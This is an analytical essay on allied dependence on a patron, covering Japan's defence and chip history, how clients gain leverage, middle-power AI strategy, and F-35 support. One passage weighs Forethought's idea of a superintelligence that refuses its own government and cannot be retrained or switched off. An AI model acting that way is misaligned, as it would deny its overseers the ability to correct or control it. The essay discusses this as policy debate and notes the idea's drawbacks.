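Japan has gradually given up the military restraint of the Cold War. It sent ships to the Indian Ocean in 2001 and troops to Iraq in 2004, though not to fight. In 2015 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's government passed laws that let Japan help defend an ally under attack if its own survival is at stake. Hughes (2017) saw Abe's approach as partly an extension of Yoshida's and partly a possible break with it. Under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, defence spending reached 2 percent of GDP in fiscal 2025, two years early (Xinhua, *Japan's ruling LDP calls for defense spending hike*, 2026).

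The Trump administration wants allies to spend 3.5 percent of GDP on defence. Japan's finance ministry proposed 50 to 60 trillion yen for the five years from fiscal 2027, which would be less than 2 percent of GDP, according to Jiji Press's *Pentagon Official Calls for Higher Japan Defense Spending* (2026). By 5 December the government was considering up to 70 trillion, compared with 43 trillion in the current plan. Jiji Press's *Takaichi Administration Eyes 5-Year Defense Budget of 70 T. Yen* (2026) attributes the higher figure to pressure from the ruling parties and conservatives. The Straits Times' *US defence chief Hegseth urges Japan to ramp up defence spending* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth told Tokyo to "pull its weight" the same day. Because Japanese conservatives and the Pentagon both want higher spending, the increase alone does not show that Japan is obeying the United States.

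The two governments are also negotiating how much Japan pays towards the cost of American forces on its territory. The current five-year agreement, worth about 1.06 trillion yen, expires in March 2027. Washington has demanded more than 3 trillion yen for the next five years, and Japan is considering about 1.5 trillion, according to *U.S. demands Japan triple troop-hosting costs to ¥3 tril over 5 years* in Japan Today. An unnamed source told Jiji Press that the weaker yen alone would raise the bill by about half (*U.S. Seen Demanding Tripling of Japan's Host Nation Support*, 2026), so the amount Japan is considering is roughly what it pays now in dollars.

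During Trump's first term, Japan put off a US demand for a fourfold increase in troop funding until Joe Biden took office. Da (2026), in *US demand of troop funding exposes Tokyo’s anxiety*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that Japan can't wait this time, because Trump has two years left. The newspaper has an interest in describing the alliance as a burden, but the point about timing is sound.

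### The six questions in Japan

| Question | Japan since 1952 |
|---|---|
| Who controls defence? | Japan commands its own forces but relies on American troops and nuclear weapons. |
| Who controls foreign policy? | Japan does, within American limits. It stayed out of American wars but did not recognise Beijing until Washington had changed course. |
| Who controls domestic government? | Japanese voters do, although the CIA secretly funded some politicians. The United States governed Okinawa until 1972. |
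| Who controls the economy and technology? | Japan does, and it long protected its industries. Its reliance on the American market and American protection gives Washington a means of pressure. |
| Who controls public speech? | The Japanese do. They have protested against the alliance in huge numbers, but their governments hid important parts of it from them. |
| Who controls the way out? | Since 1970 Japan has been able to end the treaty with a year's notice. It would then have to face China, Russia and North Korea without American protection. |

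## The 1986 US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement

In the early 1980s Japan, which relied on the United States for military protection, overtook it in memory chips. Washington responded with dumping cases and threats of retaliation. In September 1986 Japan agreed to keep its export prices up and to help foreign companies win about a fifth of the Japanese chip market. Japan's chip industry later lost most of its world market share, a decline often blamed on the agreement.

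### How Japan took the lead

The dispute was mainly about DRAMs (dynamic random-access memory), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. DRAMs from different makers are almost interchangeable, so buyers choose by price and reliability. According to Irwin (1996), in *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry*, the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986. Japan's share rose from under 30 percent to 75 percent in the same period.

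Japanese companies won this market largely by investing more. From 1978 to 1985 they put about 28 percent of their sales into plant and equipment, compared with 16 percent for American chipmakers. Many had close ties to large banks and could keep building through recessions, so they had capacity ready when demand recovered. In 1981 Hewlett-Packard reported that Japanese memory chips had far fewer defects than American ones. Subsidies mattered less. Japan's main research programme gave chipmakers $200 million over four years, and by 1986 the US government was spending ten times as much on chip research as the Japanese government, mostly for defence.

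Then computer sales slowed, and the price of a 256K DRAM, which stores about 256,000 bits, fell from $31 in early 1984 to $3 by mid-1985. American memory makers lost $2 billion in 1985 and 1986, and their Japanese competitors lost $4 billion, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. Intel and most other American companies stopped making DRAMs, and only Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Idaho, still sold them on the open market.

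### The petition and the dumping cases

In June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, filed a petition under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. American companies had 83 percent of their home market and 55 percent of Europe's, but only 11 percent of Japan's. Their share in Japan had barely moved since 1975, when Japan lifted its formal import restrictions.

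The petition identified no current government barrier. Its main complaint was that Japan's big electronics companies made their own chips and bought the rest from each other. Irwin notes that foreign companies already had nearly 20 percent of the Japanese market if it is measured as the association measured the American one, without the chips that companies made for themselves. Irwin had worked for the White House Council of Economic Advisers, whose economists doubted the industry's case, but his objection uses the association's own numbers.

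American companies and officials also brought three cases for dumping, which means selling abroad below a price that the importing country considers fair.

| Product | Who brought the case | Dumping margins |
|---|---|---|
| 64K DRAMs | Micron, June 1985 | 12 to 35 percent |
| EPROMs, memory chips that users can erase and reprogram | Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor, September 1985 | 22 to 188 percent (preliminary) |
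| DRAMs of 256K and above | The US Commerce Department itself, December 1985 | 20 to 109 percent (preliminary) |

A margin of 100 percent meant the department thought the fair price was double the actual price. That fair price included a profit of at least 8 percent, so a company could be found guilty of dumping even if it sold a chip at a profit.

Because of these cases, Japan faced a deadline at the end of July 1986, when heavy duties would take effect almost automatically. In May the House of Representatives had voted 408 to 5 for retaliation if talks failed. An American negotiator also told the Japanese that the cabinet was ready to retaliate, which was apparently a bluff. The two sides reached a deal shortly before midnight on 30 July.

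### What Japan agreed to

The agreement's public text, reproduced in *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (1986) by GATT, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, set a five-year term. Under linked agreements with the Japanese companies, the Commerce Department set a minimum American price for each company every quarter, based on its reported costs. The attached cost rules added at least 10 percent to manufacturing costs for general expenses, then 8 percent profit on the total. The minimum price of a chip that cost $2.00 to make was therefore at least $2.38.

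For sales to other countries, Japan promised only to "monitor, as appropriate, costs and export prices". American negotiators believed that this obliged Japan to stop dumping everywhere, but the text contains no such obligation.

The promise about Japan's own market was even vaguer. In the public text, Japan agreed to impress on its companies the need to use more foreign chips. A secret letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), added that the American industry expected foreign companies' share of the Japanese market to reach "slightly above 20 percent" within five years. Japan's government considered that this "can be realized" and welcomed it. Washington treated the letter as a commitment, but Tokyo denied that it had guaranteed anything.

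Either government could leave the agreement with sixty days' notice if emergency talks failed. But Reagan's *Memorandum on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade Agreement* (1986) suspended the Section 301 case only for as long as Japan met its commitments, so Japan would have faced the threat of retaliation again if it left.

### The tariffs of 1987

Japan's trade ministry had promised results it had no legal power to order. It advised companies to make fewer chips and could delay the export licences of those that ignored the advice. Chips still reached other Asian markets at low prices, and there were stories of smugglers driving them into the United States from Canada and Mexico. In March 1987 the CIA lured sales agents of the Japanese company Oki into selling DRAMs below the minimum price in Hong Kong. American officials then showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators. The foreign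 share of Japan's chip market had also hardly changed, standing at 8.6 percent in late 1986.

On 27 March President Reagan announced tariffs on up to $300 million of Japanese exports. His *Statement on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade Agreement* cites continued dumping in other countries and the lack of progress in Japan's market as the reasons. From 17 April the United States charged 100 percent tariffs on certain Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, many of them made by the big chip companies. It was the first such retaliation against Japan since the Second World War. The goods made up less than half a percent of Japan's exports to the United States, but Irwin writes that the tariffs persuaded Japanese companies to follow the ministry's directions.

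Washington lifted the tariffs related to dumping by November 1987 and kept the other $165 million in place until the two governments renewed the agreement in June 1991. By then American computer makers had organised against high chip prices, and the new agreement dropped the minimum prices. It moved the 20 percent figure into the public text, with a deadline of the end of 1992, but stated that it was not a guarantee.

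The foreign share reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992. Explanations differ:

- American officials gave the tariffs credit for the earlier rise to 13.1 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).
- Tech Monitor attributed the late jump to steady demand for American microprocessors while sales of ordinary chips for consumer goods slumped.
- Irwin finds little support for the microprocessor explanation in detailed sales data. He thinks ministry pressure and a larger American presence in Japan account for the gradual rise, and that Japan's weak economy helped at the end.

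The share fell back to about 18 percent in mid-1993, which fits the view that the recession had helped.

### Who gained

The price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although DRAM prices normally fall as a chip gets older. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to booming computer sales and partly to the production cuts that Japan's trade ministry had encouraged.

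| Group | What happened |
|---|---|
| Japanese memory makers | They earned an estimated $1.2 billion on one-megabit DRAMs in 1988 alone. |
| Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai of South Korea | The minimum prices did not bind them, and high world prices helped them enter the market faster. |
| Micron and Texas Instruments | Micron's sales rose sixfold from 1986 to 1988, and DRAMs provided up to 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits. |
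| Other American chipmakers | They sold more in Japan but did not return to DRAMs. |
| American computer makers | They paid more for memory and sometimes could not get enough. |

Irwin cites a rough estimate that American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign ones $835 million, while chip buyers lost $1.2 billion. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, also concludes that the price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. The floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy chips more cheaply than their American competitors. It also made no allowance for the learning curve, the fall in a chipmaker's costs as it gains experience. A company that expects its costs to fall may sensibly sell its first chips at a loss.

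### Did the agreement cause Japan's decline?

Japan's share of world chip sales peaked at about 50 percent in 1988 and had fallen to about 10 percent by 2019, according to the Japanese trade ministry. The peak came two years after the agreement, when Japanese memory makers were earning unusually high profits, so the minimum prices did not leave them short of money.

The market-share target reduced Japanese chipmakers' sales, but not by enough to explain their decline. The foreign share of Japan's market rose by 11.6 percentage points between 1986 and the end of 1992. In a market worth about $20 billion a year, that is about $2.3 billion, or roughly 4 percent of world chip sales at the time. Even if the agreement caused the whole increase, it would directly account for only about a tenth of the 40 points of world market share that Japan eventually lost.

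The agreement probably did more damage by helping South Korea. Samsung had begun making DRAMs in 1983, so it would have become a competitor anyway, but high prices gave it money to expand. By the early 1990s it had passed Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM maker. Japanese companies may also have learned from the production cuts to prefer high prices to new factories.

A strong yen hurt Japanese exporters as well. In September 1985 the United States, Japan and three European countries agreed in the Plaza Accord to weaken the dollar. A dollar bought about 240 yen before the accord but only about 125 by the end of 1988, which nearly doubled Japanese costs measured in dollars. But Japanese chipmakers kept losing ground even when the yen weakened sharply between 1995 and 1998.

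Demand was also shifting away from memory chips, which Japan made best. Sales of microprocessors and similar chips grew by more than 20 percent a year from 1988 to 1992, against about 7 percent for memory. Irwin observes that Japanese success in DRAMs had pushed American companies towards these more profitable products. Intel, which had abandoned DRAMs in 1985, dominated the market for personal computer processors.

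Japanese managers responded slowly to both changes. Their companies had built very durable DRAMs for mainframe computers, and many kept doing so when makers of personal computers wanted cheaper ones. Samsung invested through recessions, as Japanese companies had done a decade earlier. NEC and Hitachi merged their DRAM businesses only in 1999, and the merged company, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012. These decisions and the shift in demand explain the decline better than the agreement does, because Japan kept losing market share long after the minimum prices ended in 1991.

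### How much the security tie mattered

Although Japan relied on American troops and nuclear weapons, Irwin's account contains no threat to withdraw them if Japan refused to give in. The officials responsible for the alliance mostly argued against pressing Japan. When the administration considered asking Japan for import targets in January 1985, the secretaries of state and defence reminded Reagan of America's larger interests there, and he dropped the idea. The State Department softened its opposition only after chip executives won over Secretary of State George Shultz.

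Washington's main leverage was access to the American market, which it also used against countries that did not depend on American troops. In 1985 it opened a Section 301 case against Brazil's computer policy. The European Community, which gave Japan no military protection, also got a minimum-price agreement for chips from Japan in 1989.

Japan's dependence on American protection may help explain why it did not retaliate. When Washington threatened tariffs on European farm products in the winter of 1986–87, the European Community threatened tariffs of its own before it compromised. But most of its members also relied on American protection, so the size of its market more likely explains its threat.

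Japan later resisted American trade demands more firmly while staying in the alliance. In February 1994 Prime Minister Morihiro Hosokawa rejected President Bill Clinton's demand for numerical import targets in other industries. When the chip agreement expired in 1996, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued in *THE JAPAN-U.S. SEMICONDUCTOR ARRENGEMENT* that the agreement had done its job and needed no renewal. The two countries replaced it with a vaguer agreement, a change the Los Angeles Times (1996) linked partly to the new World Trade Organization's limits on American trade policy.

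### Allied chip firms and Pax Silica

Washington is again pressing allied chip companies, now mainly to restrict their business with China. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to align their export controls with American ones, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). The bill covers immersion lithography machines, which print circuits on all but the most advanced chips, and support for machines already in China. *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the bill is aimed at the Netherlands and Japan, and that the United States could impose controls itself if they refused.

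The Dutch company ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales under the US MATCH Act, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Congress may postpone the bill until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

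South Korean companies have faced a similar demand. In 2025 the US Commerce Department withdrew the open-ended permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese factories, and replaced it with yearly approvals.

In 1986 the United States wanted to protect its companies from competitors in Japan, an ally. The Dutch company ASML has no American rival in its most advanced chipmaking machines, and American chipmakers need them, so the Dutch government has more bargaining power than Japan had with its DRAMs. But ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington can use export controls as well as tariffs.

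The United States is also offering cooperation through Pax Silica, an alliance it started in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI and reduce dependence on China. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) counts more than twenty supporting countries and $50 million in American aid. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reports that the European Union joined in June 2026 along with Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, but that its request for guaranteed access to American AI failed. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that ten countries, including India, signed a further declaration in November that treats protecting these supply chains as a shared task.

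Membership in Pax Silica has not protected the Netherlands from American pressure. Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, noted that the dispute over the MATCH Act was still unresolved when the Dutch joined. Five months later, their foreign minister was still insisting that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls.

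## How weak clients gain leverage over strong patrons

The Dutch government can resist American demands because American chipmakers need Dutch machines. But much weaker states have also refused their patrons, including some that could not have paid their own soldiers without American money. The political scientist Robert Keohane examined this puzzle in a 1971 article, *The Big Influence of Small Allies*. America's allies bargained with Washington directly, worked through American agencies that wanted something from them, and courted Congress and the public. A small ally could concentrate on the few issues it cared about most, while Washington had to deal with the whole world.

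Keohane thought American leaders had partly created the problem. The more they believed that every ally mattered in the struggle against communism, the less they could threaten to abandon one. Fifty years later, James's *Influencing the United States* updated Keohane's list of tactics, adding lobbying by emigrant communities and what James calls bonding, which means building close political and institutional ties.

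### Where the leverage comes from

Some clients gain leverage from a location or product that the patron can't easily replace. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy's administration voted at the United Nations against Portugal's conduct in Angola, then a Portuguese colony. But the American lease on an air base in Portugal's Azores islands expired at the end of 1962. Portugal let the Americans stay without a new lease, so it could ask them to leave at any time, and Washington softened its criticism. Chatham House recommends that middle powers seek a similar position by becoming indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain.

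A client can also threaten to collapse, change sides or start a war. In June 1953 South Korean president Syngman Rhee tried to wreck the Korean War armistice talks by releasing about 27,000 North Korean prisoners, ten days after the two sides had agreed how to deal with them. American officers had a plan to overthrow him, but Washington instead promised him a defence treaty and more aid if he stopped obstructing the armistice.

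The patron's reputation also gives clients leverage, because other allies watch what happens to them. In March 1965 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, assigned 70 percent of the US aim in South Vietnam to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage America's reputation as a guarantor, and 10 percent to a better life for the South Vietnamese.

Clients can also find allies in the patron's domestic politics. Just before the 1968 American presidential election, South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, refused to join peace talks that President Lyndon Johnson had arranged. People close to Richard Nixon's campaign had encouraged Thieu to wait for a Republican president, though he also had his own reasons to refuse.

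### Conditions and free gifts

Clients often refuse reforms for a simple reason. Ending patronage or reorganising the army can threaten a government as much as the rebels do, as the political scientist Walter Ladwig argues in Good Authority's *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency*. Ladwig (2016), in *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency*, examined how the United States tried to overcome such resistance during El Salvador's civil war, which lasted from 1979 to 1992. He compared two methods:

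- An inducement is aid that the patron gives freely, hoping that goodwill will bring cooperation.
- Conditionality makes aid depend on a particular change, such as prosecuting the leaders of death squads.

Ladwig identified sixteen attempts to influence clients and found that setting conditions worked much better than offering inducements alone. Conditions worked best when the demand was clear, progress was easy to measure and there was a deadline. According to War on the Rocks, his later book added the Philippines and the early years of American involvement in South Vietnam. NDU Press (2018) summarises the result by saying that clients almost always complied when the United States set conditions and never did when it relied on inducements alone.

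The contrast is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than that summary suggests. Ucko (2017), in *Article Review 69*, points out that only three of the sixteen Salvadoran cases were inducements. Even if inducements worked half the time, all three would fail by chance one time in eight. The cases also affected each other, because a patron that fails to carry out one threat makes its next one less believable. And a patron may set conditions mainly when it already expects the client to give in.

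The bargaining also involved more than two parties. El Salvador's presidents could not always control their army, and President Ronald Reagan's White House resisted conditions that Congress wanted. In 1991 Washington restored military aid after the rebels shot down an American helicopter. Ucko writes that the restored aid encouraged the army to attack so hard that it endangered the peace talks. He also doubts that the patron always knows best. In 1984 American officials pushed El Salvador into unpopular austerity measures, and its economy barely grew for the rest of the decade.

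Ladwig's finding still helps explain Keohane's puzzle. Much of a client's leverage comes from the patron's reluctance to withhold aid, and that leverage shrinks once the client believes the patron will withhold it.

### South Vietnam and Afghanistan

In late 1961 Kennedy offered South Vietnam more aid and advisers, and asked President Ngo Dinh Diem for reforms and a share in his government's decisions. Diem told the American ambassador that his country did not want to be a protectorate. Washington dropped most of its demands and sent the help anyway. Two years later, after Diem repressed Buddhist protesters, Washington suspended some aid and let plotting generals know it would not stop them. They overthrew and killed him. The coup removed a stubborn client but made the United States more responsible for the weaker governments that followed.

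By the time Thieu rejected a draft peace agreement in October 1972, the United States had much less to lose. Nixon had withdrawn nearly all American ground troops and opened relations with China, whose expansion the war was partly meant to prevent. In January 1973 he told Thieu that the United States would sign without him if necessary and then end its aid. Thieu gave in. Nixon had also promised to respond with force if North Vietnam broke the agreement, but when it launched its final offensive in 1975, Nixon was out of office and the United States did not intervene.

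Afghanistan's president, Hamid Karzai, was equally hard to direct. In 2010 American-backed investigators arrested one of his aides on suspicion of bribery, and Karzai had him released within hours. The New York Times reported that the CIA was paying the aide, even though others in the American government wanted to prosecute him. In 2013 Karzai refused to sign an agreement to keep American troops in the country after 2014, although an assembly he had called approved it. The United States threatened to withdraw all its troops, but he left office without signing. His successor, Ashraf Ghani, had the agreement signed the day after taking office.

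Ghani had less leverage once the Americans decided to leave. In February 2020 the United States signed a withdrawal agreement with the Taliban that provided for the release of up to 5,000 prisoners held by Ghani's government, which had not taken part in the talks. Ghani objected at first, but released them over the following months.

### Ulbricht and the Berlin Wall

East Germany depended on Soviet troops and economic help, yet it pushed the Soviet Union towards building the Berlin Wall. Harrison (1993), in *Ulbricht and the Concrete ‘Rose’*, reconstructed this pressure from East German and Soviet archives. East German leader Walter Ulbricht wanted to close the border with West Berlin, where his citizens were escaping, and to sign a separate peace treaty that would give him control of the Western powers' routes into the city. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev preferred to negotiate with the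 West and told him to wait.

Khrushchev could not easily abandon Ulbricht, because he thought the failure of communism in East Germany would discredit the Soviet system. Ulbricht made use of this fear. In September 1960, without consulting Moscow, East German guards began checking the papers of Western diplomats in Berlin. That November Khrushchev promised large-scale economic support, though he balked at a request for 68 tons of gold. In January 1961, on the day Ulbricht sent Khrushchev a fifteen-page letter of proposals, an East German delegation arrived unannounced in Moscow on its way to China, the Soviet Union's rival.

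More than 100,000 people fled East Germany in the first half of 1961, and another 30,000 in July. That summer Ulbricht told the Soviet ambassador that collapse was inevitable if the border stayed open. Khrushchev agreed to close it, and the closure began on 13 August. Harrison concludes that Ulbricht's influence grew as his country came closer to collapse, a case of what the economist Thomas Schelling called strength through weakness.

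A client with this kind of leverage can gain by making its own problems worse. Ulbricht's campaign to force farmers into collectives had driven many of them out of East Germany. At a press conference in June he said, "Nobody has the intention of building a wall", and the number of refugees rose sharply. Harrison thinks Ulbricht probably meant to cause alarm and force Khrushchev to act, but she found no document that proves it.

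Khrushchev never gave Ulbricht his treaty, which might have led to war with the United States, and he also refused to close the air routes. The Wall suited Khrushchev better because it stopped the refugees at a much lower risk and kept Ulbricht from gradually taking over West Berlin. A Soviet diplomat who had served in East Berlin told Harrison that Ulbricht's pressure explained 90 percent of the decision, but that is one man's recollection, and Harrison did not have the records of the top Soviet leadership. She herself claims only that Khrushchev probably would not have built the Wall when he did without the pressure.

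### Illustration: when a patron should give in

A patron should concede when the probability it assigns to the client's defection, multiplied by what it would lose from that defection, is greater than what it would lose by conceding. A client can therefore gain leverage when the patron comes to see defection as more likely or more damaging, and lose it when either estimate falls.

Suppose a client that makes chip equipment asks for the same access to AI models that the patron's own companies have. Granting this would leave the patron 12 points worse off (an invented number).

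| Situation | Loss if the client defects | Believed chance of defection | Expected loss | Patron's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patron has no other supplier | 200 | 10% | 20 | Concede |
| The patron has partly replaced the client | 80 | 10% | 8 | Refuse |
| The client makes its threat more believable | 80 | 20% | 16 | Concede |
| The patron has a decisive AI lead | 10 | 100% | 10 | Refuse |

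The client can recover its leverage in the second situation by finding another buyer or openly preparing to switch sides. Neither would work in the last situation, because the patron would lose less from the client's defection, even if it were certain, than from making the concession. A decisive lead in AI could create this last situation if it let the patron design and build replacements for what its allies supply. Such a lead could also make the threat of defection less believable, since the client would have no comparable power to turn to. Before then, a close race could increase the client's leverage, because the patron might lose its lead if it lost a supplier.

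The calculation assumes that conceding eliminates the danger. If it only reduces the danger, the patron should count only the reduction. This helps explain why Khrushchev built the Wall but withheld the treaty. Once the Wall stopped most refugees, a treaty would have done little more to prevent collapse. The calculation also leaves out the patron's ability to punish or replace the client, as the United States did with Diem.

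### Forethought's plan for middle powers

Forethought proposes using this leverage before it disappears. In the first stage of its plan, middle powers would supply the United States with chips, sites for data centres, and diplomatic and military support. In return, their companies would get frontier AI on the same terms as American ones, and their armed forces would get access comparable to the American military's. The middle powers would also buy shares in the leading AI companies and use American models so widely that cutting them off would be expensive. If Washington still refused access, they would threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

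The threat to turn to China is the weakest part of the plan. Forethought admits that it is far outside what politicians would now consider. It also conflicts with the rest of the plan, because a country that has backed Washington loyally and built its economy on American models would struggle to convince anyone that it might leave. If those models were widely used, cutting the country off would hurt the supplier, but it would probably hurt the customer more.

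A coalition would be able to make a stronger threat than a single client. *The Future's Not Set*, by the blogger guywj, discusses Judith Dada's proposal to combine Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment and other countries' strengths. The United States might replace one of these suppliers, but would struggle to replace them all at once. But it could offer each member a separate deal to leave.

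Forethought also suggests that allies might one day demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. The United States would then still lose heavily by cutting them off, even after it had won the AI race. But Washington would have to accept the switches while it still needed its allies, and might later find a way to disable them.

The second stage is a safeguard in case the first fails. Middle powers would demand a pause in AI development and, failing that, a superintelligence designed to refuse to help the United States attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. This would protect allies, who under the Vassal's Wager can only hope that the winner treats them well. On an optimistic view, the United States would give up little, since it could still become very rich and has no great wish to conquer its allies.

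Forethought also makes the pessimistic case. The promise would bind only if no future American government could retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. The United States would in effect have to hand military and political power to AI permanently. Allies would also struggle to verify this, because they would have to judge whether people and other AI systems could defeat the restricted one, which is more like predicting the winner of a civil war than inspecting software. Allies can take more modest steps now, such as asking Washington to disclose the rules its government AI systems follow and to design military AI to obey international law.

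### Leicht and Caffarra on industrial AI

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, also wants middle powers to offer the United States something it needs. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that they should combine their industrial strengths with American models. An AI may design a new medicine, but somebody still has to test it and build the factory. He would rather these countries signed agreements with AI companies than with the US government, because companies that had invested in allied countries would lobby against cutting those countries off. The small allies Keohane described similarly sought supporters in Washington.

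Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that this would move Europe's dependence from the cloud into the factory. To be useful, a model would need a manufacturer's designs, trade secrets, prices and profit margins, and Caffarra doubts that they would stay in Europe. She compares the proposal to Europe's experience with app stores and search engines. European businesses expected fair terms because the platforms needed them, but each business needed the platform far more. She proposes instead that Europe build its own computing and AI.

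Their dispute over the word "vassalage" hides several disagreements about facts.

| Question | Leicht | Caffarra | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a factory change models after integration? | Each side would depend on the other, so neither could exploit it. | The factory would have no real alternative. | The time and cost of moving a working production line to another model |
| Will open-weight models be good enough? | Their lag behind the frontier, about four months in mid-2026, will grow. | They have greatly narrowed the gap. | Their performance on actual factory work |
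| Who will keep the profits? | Allies with manufacturing capacity can win a share. | They will go mainly to whoever controls the models and computing. | Prices and margins after several contract renewals |
| Can Europe build its own? | An allied frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years and probably won't happen. | Europe has to build its own or lose again. | Whether governments commit the money |

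Historical evidence on profits gives some support to both sides. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, which supports Leicht's position. But that figure is an average across the economy, and Apple has charged app developers commissions of up to 30 percent.

Leicht agrees with Caffarra that middle powers need a frontier model of their own to be fully protected. He also admits that the United States has an incentive to rebuild its industry and stop needing theirs. He recommends integration because he doesn't expect governments to pay for their own model.

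The ability to switch models cheaply matters most, because it lets a manufacturer use American models without becoming captive to them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees with Leicht that industrial AI is the best opening for middle powers, but says they need enough portability and choice to keep dependence from becoming subordination. Before signing a long contract, a company could test whether it can switch by running part of a factory on a rival provider's model for a month.

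## Allies that depend on a patron's weapons, software and maintenance

A factory can try a rival's AI model for a month, but an air force that buys an American fighter usually keeps it for decades. It owns the aircraft outright and still needs the seller for several things:

- spare parts, and repairs that only the maker can do
- software updates, which fix faults and let the aircraft carry new weapons
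- mission data, the files that describe enemy radars and missiles to the aircraft's computer
- targeting intelligence, such as the coordinates of a command post
- satellite links between pilots, drones and headquarters

A country can stockpile spare parts but not future satellite images. A supplier's power therefore depends on how quickly the weapon would fail without support and how long the owner would need to find a substitute.

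### The F-35 and the alleged kill switch

Twenty countries have joined the programme for the F-35, an American stealth fighter. In March 2025, after Washington stopped sending arms and intelligence to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether it could also switch off its allies' F-35s remotely. On 18 March, the Pentagon office that runs the programme denied that such a switch existed, according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*. Belgium's chief of defence had seen no sign of one, and the Swiss government said it needed nobody's consent to use the jet in its own defence.

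Nobody has produced evidence that exported F-35s contain a kill switch, though outsiders can't inspect the software, and sellers and buyers both have reasons to sound reassuring. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that the United States doesn't need one, because it could ground a fleet by withdrawing support.

Much of that support passes through a computer network called ALIS, which the Pentagon is replacing with a newer one, ODIN. The jet reports its faults by radio while it is still in the air, so that mechanics can have the right parts ready when it lands, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025). The network also carries the mission data files, which work roughly like this:

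1. A US Air Force unit turns intelligence about enemy air defences into files for each foreign customer. The customers pay the whole cost, but American policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States.
2. Ground crews load the files through ALIS or ODIN before a flight.
3. The jet's computer compares the signals it picks up with the files, identifies what is sending them, and plots the route on which the enemy is least likely to detect it.
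4. After landing, crews download what the sensors recorded, which can improve the next set of files.

Without new files, the jet would still fly and fire. But if an enemy moved its missile batteries or changed its radar signals, the computer could plot a route straight past them. Old files might be good enough for months in peacetime but only days or weeks in a war. Britain wanted its own laboratory for reprogramming the jet, but the United States finally refused in 2009, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ.

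Spare parts would run out more slowly. Many of the F-35's electronic units are sealed, and owners have to send them to approved facilities for repair. Suppose a country has 40 F-35s and half can fly, close to the American fleet's recent average. If a tenth of the working jets broke down permanently each month (an invented rate), about 11 would still fly after six months and 6 after a year. Mechanics could slow the decline by stripping grounded jets for parts.

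In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air defence missiles. It kept jets that Turkey had paid for and dropped Turkish companies from the supply chain. Israel is the only owner that has negotiated a real exception. It can fly its F-35s without the ALIS or ODIN logistics systems, install its own software and do the heaviest maintenance itself, although it still needs parts from abroad.

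Several governments reconsidered buying the F-35 in 2025. Canada reviewed its order for 88 jets, Portugal's defence minister questioned whether to buy any, and Spain decided to stay with European fighters. Other governments bought more, including Denmark, which ordered another 16 in October even though the chairman of its parliament's defence committee, Rasmus Jarlov, had said in March that he regretted choosing the jet. He could imagine Washington demanding Greenland and threatening to disable Danish weapons.

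The alternatives help explain Denmark's decision. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the London institute RUSI, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35. He also pointed out that a country's reliance on American satellites, communications and munitions is a bigger problem than its fighter's data files.

### Iran's F-14s

Iran's air force kept flying long after it lost its American supplier. It had received 79 F-14 fighters from the United States by the time of the 1979 revolution. The American technicians who maintained the jets had already left when the United States imposed an embargo that November, after Iranian students seized its embassy in Tehran.

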